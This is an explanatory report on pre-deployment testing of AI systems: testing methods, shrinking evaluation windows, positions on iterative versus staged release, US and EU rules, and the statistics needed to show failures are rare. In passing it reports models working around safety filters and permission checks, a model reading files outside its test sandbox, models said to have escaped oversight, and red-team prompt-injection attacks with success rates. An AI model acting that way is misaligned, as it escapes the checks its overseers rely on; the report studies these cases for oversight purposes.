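# How much testing AI systems need before wide deployment, and what failure records show

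## What release and testing involve, and how long testing now takes

Developers usually test a new artificial intelligence (AI) system before releasing it to the public. Pre-release testing covers every check that anyone makes on the system before outside users get it, from standard sets of questions to trials under realistic conditions. No amount of testing finds every fault, so someone has to decide when the system is ready. Releasing it too early exposes people to faults that more testing would have found, such as a driverless car misjudging a junction or a chatbot suggesting a dangerous dose. Waiting too long withholds any good the system would have done and delays learning what only use can reveal. Regulators face the same choice when they decide what to require before approval.

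OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can foresee all the ways people will use or abuse a system. The case for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive systems and using what developers learn from each to make the next one safer, rests on this limit. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that view, but academics without products to sell describe the same limit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that the data a system receives in use increasingly differs from the data its developers tested it on, that users change their behaviour in response to the system, and that the model is usually part of a larger software pipeline that tests of the model alone do not cover.

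### From internal use to wide deployment

Developers rarely release an AI system all at once. Limited deployment means real use by a small, monitored group, often starting with the company's own staff, followed by invited customers or vetted organisations. Wide deployment means release to the general public or to customers at scale. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and decides at each step whether to continue or stop. Post-release monitoring, which means systematically watching for failures once a system is out, is also part of the release process if the developer can still correct, restrict or withdraw the system.

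The steps vary widely in length. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. About two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. By then, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it had built safeguards that send certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations had access first and that paying subscribers would follow within days. A step of a few days can expose an obvious fault, but it leaves little time for slow or rare harms to appear, or for anyone to act on them.

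It is unclear where deployment begins when a company's own staff already use the model for real work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during "prerelease testing" the models helped engineers complete large software migrations and designed three working electronic devices, among other things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also describes extensive day-to-day use by researchers and engineers before release. (A system card is a technical report on how a developer built, evaluated and deployed a system, as Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains.) Anthropic monitored that internal use and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. These failures happened on live company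 systems before what the company calls deployment.

Some models never reach the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers released and unreleased models, and the company has said it has no plans to release two of the unreleased ones. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by adding a check before internal use. Anthropic has a review process, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, which can block a model from internal use. Internal use and public use start on different dates, sometimes months apart, so a claim that a developer tested a system "before deployment" is informative only if it is clear which date it refers to. Organisations that buy AI systems face a similar problem, because they may have to install a system in their own environment before formal testing can begin,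 according to *Evaluate*, the Australian government's guidance for its agencies.

### What each kind of test can reveal

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It allows a fair comparison between systems and shows whether a system can do those tasks in one set-up. The set-up affects the score more than a single published number suggests. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness (the set of tools through which a model works), and 99.9% when the benchmark's creators gave it an especially powerful one. Both scores are valid, but they describe different systems built around the same model, and a customer may use another system again.

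In red teaming, testers attack the system to make it misbehave. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives some idea of how hard it is to find, but doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. The result also depends on the attacker. Anthropic used an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan to plant hidden instructions in the material that a coding agent reads. With one layer of protection switched off, 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 56.87% of its attempts succeeded. In every successful attack in that second round, Fable 5.1's safety filter had diverted the request to an older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so testing the new model alone would have missed the product's weakness.

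An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference probably comes from the change itself. This makes the method good at detecting shifts in common, measurable outcomes, such as complaints or abandoned tasks. It is poor at detecting rare harms, which show up only with an enormous number of users, and the public is already exposed to the new version while the test runs.

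In a shadow run, the new system processes live inputs without acting on them, so nobody is at risk, and engineers compare its output with what the existing system or a human operator did. A shadow run cannot show how the system's surroundings would have responded to its actions. For example, a pedestrian cannot step back in response to braking that a car only computed. OpenAI ran a similar test when it simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful, but staff at an AI company are not typical users.

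In a field trial, people use the system in its real setting for a set period, under observation. Only this kind of test shows whether a doctor overrides a correct warning or a driver stops watching the road. It exposes participants to some risk, and the findings may not apply to another hospital or city.

Two complications apply to all of these methods. First, most benchmarks and nearly all red teaming are unrepresentative by design, meaning that their inputs do not come from the same mix of situations as real use. Second, AI systems may give different outputs to the same input, so running a test once establishes little. *Evaluate* adds that a small change to an AI system can have large effects, so AI systems need more thorough regression testing (running old tests again after a change) than ordinary software.

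### Failures, incidents and rates

A failure is any case where a system does something it shouldn't, or doesn't do something it should, whether or not anyone is harmed. An incident is a reported event in which the operation or use of an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or a quick reaction. A robotaxi that runs a red light on an empty street has failed. If it runs the light and a cyclist has to swerve to avoid it, that is also a near miss, and many databases would list it as an incident if someone reported it, though their criteria differ. Most failures never become incidents, either because they didn't harm or nearly harm anyone or because nobody reported them.

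Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as miles driven or messages answered. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure.

A count of failures can be turned into a rate only if the number of attempts is known. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of about 0.07%. Two successes in 28 attempts would have been a rate of about 7%. In the same test, five attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic rightly declined to call either model safer, since at such low rates the difference could be noise. The 0.07% is also a rate per attempt by an attacker optimised against those scenarios, so it does not estimate how often a customer's session will go wrong.

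In other cases, the exposure is known quite well but the number of failures is not. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so again there is no failure rate, and nobody could calculate one without going back through the raw transcripts.

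### How long testing takes

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which wrote in April 2023 that after GPT-4 finished training it had spent more than six months "working across the organization to make it safer and more aligned" before public release. That time included improving the model as well as testing it.

Later reports give far shorter times. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o, in 2024, into a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times published a story that many outlets repeated. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarized it as saying that testers who used to have months now had days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributed the claim to eight people familiar with the matter. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted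 a current tester who objected to the change, and reported that some evaluators had less than a week. Eight sources are a good number for a story of this kind, and the reported drop in testing time is credible, but its size is less certain. City AM compared the days with GPT-4's six months, but the six months ran from the end of training to release, while the days were what particular groups of evaluators had for their share of the work.

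The firmest numbers for 2026 concern outside testers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days. It ran a small number of tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR reported later in September 2026 that it again had 10 business days for Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks. In both cases METR assessed only how far the model could speed up AI research, and left the rest of its behaviour to others.

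*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects published testing windows and the standards that apply to them. The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. METR's windows were half that long. That alone does not show that Anthropic fell below the code's figure, since the company ran most of its evaluations in-house. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented window among recent models.

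More days would not fix every weakness in testing, because some tests do not exist yet when a model arrives. Apollo, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without building more hard tasks. Such measurements have also become imprecise. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 16 hours or more half the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours for that task length.

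The length of a testing period also doesn't show how much testing was done. For the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of test transcripts and had experts read hundreds of them. With enough hardware, a developer can generate transcripts on almost any schedule. It is harder to speed up expert reading or the discovery of problems that emerge only with long use. Anthropic said its evidence on Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than its evidence on Mythos 5 because staff had used the newer model less.

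The timing of testing also matters. METR dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. That left time to act on a finding, but also time for the model to change, and METR had evaluated an early snapshot. For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, OpenAI gave METR the final version in June 2026, along with a version without safeguards and the model's raw written reasoning.

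These outside testers work on the companies' terms. METR's agreement with Anthropic was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the text of the summaries before METR signed them off. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. Even so, outside testers find things that developers miss. An external partner, not Anthropic's own evaluations, caught Mythos 5.1 reading files outside a test's sealed environment. But developers decide who gets access. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although they had worked together before.

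## Positions on how much testing should come before release

Everyone in this debate accepts that AI systems need some testing before release and that tests will miss some faults. They disagree about what to do with the faults that remain. Some would release early and fix faults as they appear. Others want developers either to prove a system safe before selling it, as drug companies must, or to widen access in steps and stop at an agreed warning sign. Still others expect most of the protection to come from outside the model, through courts, ordinary security measures and institutions that can absorb a failure. An organisation can move between these positions, as OpenAI has. It released the language model GPT-2 in steps in 2019. Around the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, it openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank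 CSIS. By 2025 it was the best-known defender of learning through release.

### Iterative deployment

In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* based its case for deployment on a claim about the pace of progress. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive suddenly. In that case, experience with a weak system would teach little about the strong one, and a developer could prepare only by treating current models with more caution than their abilities justify. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. On this view, each system provides evidence about its successor, so a developer that withholds one knows less when it releases the next. The company concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

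Learning from each release works if consecutive systems are similar enough for the lessons to carry over, if somebody notices the failures, and if the failures are small enough to recover from. Steady gains in usefulness don't guarantee any of these conditions. A model might improve steadily at programming and at some point become able to break into a bank's network. The damage it could do would then jump without any jump in its programming scores.

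The best evidence for the policy predates the argument for it. In June 2020 OpenAI began giving outside developers access to its model GPT-3 through an API, which let their software use the model on OpenAI's servers. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and, for its code-writing model Codex, malware. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it later stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes and had not expected others to be so common. They included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

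Early on, OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it guessed, reasonably, that misuse would resemble the long articles propagandists had previously written by hand. A pilot study of longer outputs then found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and the company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. A benchmark could not have corrected this error, because the guess was about what people would do. The academic benchmarks OpenAI had used had other weaknesses. Some covered only occupational gender bias, some set multiple-choice questions although real users ask for free text, and many prompts differed in style from what users type.

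This evidence supports early release in a limited form. GPT-3 began as a private beta. OpenAI reviewed what customers were building, limited how much they could use the model, and kept a waiting list until it was more confident that it could detect misuse and respond. It learned about long outputs by working with a small number of customers. OpenAI therefore did much of its learning during limited deployment, before deploying the model widely. The report also gives no failure rate. Its figure of "hundreds of actors" includes only the misuse that OpenAI caught, and the report gives no total number of users or amount of use to compare it with.

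Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that lessons carry over from one major system to the next. In Nolan's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), he told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, whereas some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as releases that plausibly broke with what came before. He is most worried about a future model that makes existing safeguards stop working and also makes their failure far more dangerous. He thinks the two would quite likely happen together, since one is a key cause of the other.

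OpenAI anticipated part of this. It still tests before release and describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which concedes much of Trager's argument. Experience with one model can justify a shorter test of the next only if testing has shown that the two are alike in the relevant respects. The 2022 report predicted that more powerful systems would often take more time to evaluate and align, but reported testing times have since mostly become shorter.

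Hamza Chaudhry leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long raised concerns about AI's risks. He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities and behaviours before anyone has fully dealt with them, and he called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". A defender can answer that laboratory testing would never have found many of these faults, so waiting would only have postponed the harm, and that a fault which surfaces among a few users hurts fewer people. This is a good answer for medical spam but a poor one where a single failure could do permanent damage. The same distinction matters in formal economic models of learning from use.

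OpenAI makes an exception for such cases. It says that if a model's risks became unacceptable relative to its benefits, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed. In the post, OpenAI does not specify how much risk would be unacceptable, and refers readers to its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks. The lack of a threshold matters even to people who favor iterative deployment. thezvi agrees with it for current models, given proper precautions, but thinks it can work well only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

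### Proof of safety before sale

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher of science at the Florida Institute of Technology, wants AI systems tested in controlled experiments on informed volunteers before release, with the burden of proof on the developer. In *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill, he imagined a drug company using OpenAI's language to announce that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address its product's known safety issues. Nobody would accept that from a drug company, which must first make a case for safety and effectiveness using trials on volunteers who know what they are agreeing to.

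How far the comparison holds depends on what a drug trial measures. Investigators give a fixed compound at a set dose to patients with a particular condition, give comparable patients a placebo or the standard treatment, and compare an outcome chosen in advance, such as deaths within a year. They look for a safe dose in a few dozen people in early phases, then for a benefit in hundreds or thousands in later ones. If the results are good, the regulator approves the drug only for that condition.

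A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the condition a drug is meant to treat. The same system may polish a cover letter, debug a payroll program and answer a question about chest pain, and no single outcome would show whether it did all three safely. A trial with 3,000 volunteers would measure its performance only on the tasks those volunteers brought. Experts would therefore have to choose the outcomes, and they could choose the wrong ones. A trial of GPT-3 designed in 2020 around OpenAI's own fears would have measured political disinformation and probably missed the medical spam.

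Other differences weaken the analogy. A drug's harms fall mostly on the person who takes it, so that person's consent covers most of the risk. When someone uses a model to run a scam, the victim has not consented to the risk, and a trial of volunteers would not have included the scammer. Drugs also stay the same for decades, whereas Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026. The last phase of a drug trial alone often takes years.

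Supporters of the drug model can fall back on approving specific uses instead of whole AI models. Software that looks for tumours in mammograms has a defined condition, a patient group and a measurable outcome, and regulators already clear such products as medical devices. A system that ranks job applicants could go through a similar process. But people will still ask a general assistant about their chest pain, whatever uses regulators have approved. Medicine has a similar problem because doctors may prescribe a drug for conditions that no trial covered, but in that case a doctor judges whether the drug suits the patient.

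Another option is to require proof only about a few severe hazards, such as help with making a pathogen. This gives the tester a defined question, but it requires proof that something is absent, and the strength of that proof depends on how well the tester searched. A regulator who had stopped after Gray Swan's first round of attacks on Fable 5.1 would have seen much more reassuring results than the second round produced.

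The burden of proof is the strongest part of the drug analogy, because it applies whether or not chatbots resemble pills. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models before both internal and external deployment. This is less than Mizrahi wants, since a developer could meet the standards without proving its product safe in general, but it would still take the release decision away from the company that profits from it.

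*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a commentary on one blueprint for federal rules, warns that a pre-release check is binding only to the extent that the responsible agency can enforce it. In that blueprint, the agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which would need the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The institute adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. A government that can inspect every nuclear power station could presumably staff this too, but some of the necessary tests do not exist yet, and staff alone will not solve that.

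Drug regulators do not rely on trials alone either. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 volunteers. Mizrahi himself points out that researchers keep studying a drug after approval, in larger populations and over longer periods. Even the strictest of the proposed systems therefore includes learning from use, but unlike iterative deployment, it requires the seller to get approval before wide release.

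### Staged release with thresholds

Under a staged release with thresholds, the developer widens access in steps, taking each one only if the results so far fall within a limit set beforehand. For example, a developer might expand access from staff to invited customers only if severe failures stay below one in 100,000 sessions.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, which was new. Fearing malicious use, the company withheld the full version and published a small one with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners studied how convincing people found the text and how reliably software could detect it. With the final release, the company wrote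 that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics, many of them academics, had called its fears overblown or disingenuous from the start, and some suspected a publicity stunt, as Nolan recounts.

Six years later OpenAI seemed to side with the critics. It attributed its handling of GPT-2 to its old belief that AGI would arrive suddenly, which had led it to treat models with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who had been closely involved in the release, objected publicly. He wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting sudden AGI. Brundage was also the first named author of the 2022 report on GPT-3, which is the best evidence for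 iterative deployment, the policy OpenAI was now contrasting with the GPT-2 release.

Brundage has the better case on the history. Four releases over nine months, with research in between, look like iterative deployment by any reasonable definition. It is harder to say whether the caution was worth the delay, and the lack of misuse does not settle it. If well-informed people in February 2019 had put the chance of serious misuse at one in 20, a nine-month delay might still have been sensible, even though they would have expected no serious misuse. thezvi similarly argues that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that OpenAI went step by step to test them while it could still turn the model off.

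That last claim is only partly true of GPT-2. OpenAI published the model's parameters for anyone to download, so it could not take back the small version after release and could only decide not to publish the next size. Customers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could switch it off. thezvi draws this distinction in general terms and argues that a developer can responsibly move much faster when it keeps the model on its own machines.

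GPT-2's release also had steps without thresholds. OpenAI did not announce in advance how much misuse would stop the sequence, and "no strong evidence" is an easy condition to meet if nobody has defined strong evidence. This was Brundage's main worry about the 2025 post, which he read as setting a burden of proof under which the company should "just keep shipping" unless people have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Setting a threshold in advance settles the burden of proof before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date.

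A system can pass every threshold in a staged release and still fail at scale, because the first users are rarely typical and short stages can miss rare or slow harms. The developer also usually sets the thresholds and can change them. OpenAI says it builds revision into its Preparedness Framework to avoid locking in obsolete safety methods. Tests do go out of date, but the power to revise them also lets a developer under commercial pressure relax a threshold it is about to cross. Supporters of staged release can reply that an outside body should approve such changes and that each stage should last long enough to measure failures relative to the amount of use. These requirements would make staged release more like the approval systems that many developers hoped it would replace.

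Trager thought that OpenAI had not shown its new standards to be better than the earlier ones, and Nolan noted that the term "staged deployment" does not appear in the 2025 post. Some of the practice remains, since the post discusses limiting risky models to trusted users, but it contains no commitment about when OpenAI would do so.

### Light testing, with liability and resilience

The most developed recent case for looking beyond the model is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University. They expect AI to change society over decades, about as fast as electricity or the internet did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the methods improve quickly. That would leave time to notice problems and adjust. They favour building resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm,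 over trying to keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it.

Phishing is their clearest example. A model asked for a persuasive email usually cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the text may be identical. More testing before release will not change this. An email provider can see the sender's address, the link and the thousand identical messages, so it can block them. On this view, much of the effort developers put into making models refuse would do more good if it went into spam filters, defences at banks and software maintenance. These defences also work against attackers who use an untested model.

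Narayanan and Kapoor object to restrictions on general models, not to testing. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that a single failure could affect everyone at once. They approve of the strict rules that already slow adoption in high-stakes fields such as medicine, and they want governments to collect better evidence, for instance through incident reporting.

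The position works only if problems can be corrected afterwards, and liability is supposed to give companies a reason to prevent harm in the first place. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes will test as much as is financially worthwhile, so a regulator does not have to guess the right amount. But a court needs an identifiable harm, a cause it can trace and a defendant who can pay, and the worst imaginable failures might lack all three. The law is also unfinished. The blueprint for federal rules that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed uses liability for severe harms as its backstop, but sets out that liability only as a single principle. The institute thinks that turning the principle into a workable standard is the hardest part, and that the rest of the scheme depends on it.

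A deeper disagreement concerns how fast AI will progress. thezvi accuses OpenAI of assuming "economic normal", a future in which property, wages and basic rights work roughly as they do now, and the same criticism applies to Narayanan and Kapoor. If AI progress outran institutions, nobody would be in a position to correct mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that resilience is valuable even then, because better software security and working incident reporting help whether progress is fast or slow. That is a good argument for building such defences, but it does not show that they are enough on their own. The coalition that wrote to the Senate pointed to incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI models escaped human oversight and even, in its words, committed cybersecurity crimes.

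### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines several of these ideas. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on credit, come closest to the drug model. Before sale, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that were set in advance and suit its "intended purpose". This requires a defined use, which a general-purpose model lacks. Unlike a drug company, the provider can usually certify its own compliance. After sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure.

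General-purpose models have been subject to separate duties since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation, its developer must evaluate it, test it with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but does not need permission to release it. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On either timetable, it is too early to know whether these duties prevent failures.

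American states have mostly asked for disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on their risk assessments when they release a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It does not set a level of safety that a model must reach, so in effect each company chooses its own thresholds and must write them down. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around such published frameworks.

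President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and federal practice diverged from the written policy within days. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The access period therefore comes before limited deployment, not just public release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after classified tests of their cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it gave bad medical advice would fall outside the framework. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

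The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three potential gaps in this arrangement: major developers could decline to take part, agencies could define the covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to find the risks. Events soon made the first look less likely. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce had identified vulnerabilities that could allow misuse and ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals, including its own employees. The public lost access to both models. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week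 government standoff*).

OpenAI quickly adapted its plans, and on 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly, saying the government had requested this. Approval for a broad launch reportedly came on 8 July. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, describes this sequence and concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. That think tank is close to the Democrats, but people on the right reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's earlier warning that the order would amount to involuntary pre-approval, and argues that both episodes confirm it. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments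 but calls this system arbitrary and after the fact.

The government's power here resembles licensing more than its procedure does. An applicant for a licence can normally read the standard and appeal a refusal. Commerce withdrew Fable 5 after its public release, which is closer to a product recall. GPT-5.6 went through something like a staged release, in which the government decided when to take the next step but did not publish the threshold. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but kept it secret. When Conner (2026) returned to the subject in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Secrecy harms safety as well as fairness, because other developers cannot learn from a decision without seeing the reasons for it. Conner does not object to the power itself. He accepts that the action against Anthropic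 may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

A second voluntary arrangement followed on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding". The White House has since given the companies until 31 December to hire their auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Such an auditor checks whether a company follows its own procedures, which is useful, but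 a company can follow them perfectly and still release a model that it failed to test properly.

Congress is considering firmer rules. A draft called the Great American AI Act would create a voluntary federal testing programme and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in who does the testing and what a developer must show.

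| Proposal | Who tests | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval of each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft; Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with government standards, tested before internal as well as external deployment |

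MONITOR is the closest to drug approval, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. FRONTIER leaves more to the verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, defended that approach in a statement endorsing an earlier version of the bill, collected by Capitol Releases. He argued that fixed rules will fail because AI moves faster than any law can, and that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes will do better. But if developers could choose their verifiers, and verifiers lost nothing when a model they approved failed, competition would reward the most lenient verifiers.

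The SAFE AI Act draws on more of the four positions than rival proposals do. It would require a government check before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, the remedy that supporters of light testing prefer. Because evaluators would test models before internal deployment, the act would cover the months when only a company's own staff use a model. The draft would let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. This might answer Trager's objection, since iterative deployment needs smaller steps between systems.

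None of this is law. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

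## How many tests it takes to show that failures are rare

Suppose a chatbot can be released only if it has fewer than one severe failure per 100,000 sessions. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, a tester would need to run about 300,000 sessions without a severe failure. Developers can use the same calculation, which also applies to cars and aircraft software, to work out which safety claims they can realistically test before release.

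### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its uses, and testers run n independent tests on inputs drawn from the same mix as real use. The system passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)^n. A system that fails once in 100 uses will pass ten tests in a row about 90% of the time, but 300 in a row only about 5% of the time. Ten clean tests are therefore poor evidence against a failure rate of 1%, and 300 are good evidence.

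After n tests without failure, the claim that the failure rate is below p has confidence

C = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least one of the tests. It is not the chance that the system meets the target, which also depends on how likely that was before testing.

Solving for the number of tests gives

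n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. So 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests without a failure, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/p. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 50% more tests, while a target ten times stricter takes ten times as many. If one test fails, 95% confidence may still be possible, but it then takes about 4.7/p tests in total.

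Modest targets are quite practical. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), give the example of software that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown system. If it handles 4,602 demands without failure, engineers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000. (The formula above gives 4,603. A Bayesian calculation that starts with no opinion about the failure rate needs one test fewer.)

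Safety benchmarks for language models are too small to rule out rare failures. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight of them for the research arm of a security company. AdvBench, a well-known one, has 520 prompts, so answering all of them harmlessly shows only that a model's rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below about 1 in 175. The largest of the eight has 2,100 prompts, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 700. Kaur does not dismiss benchmarks, since 520 harmless answers are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%. But a model that gave a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass AdvBench 59% of the time, and one that did so half as often would pass 77% of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish between them.

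### Road deaths and rare chatbot faults

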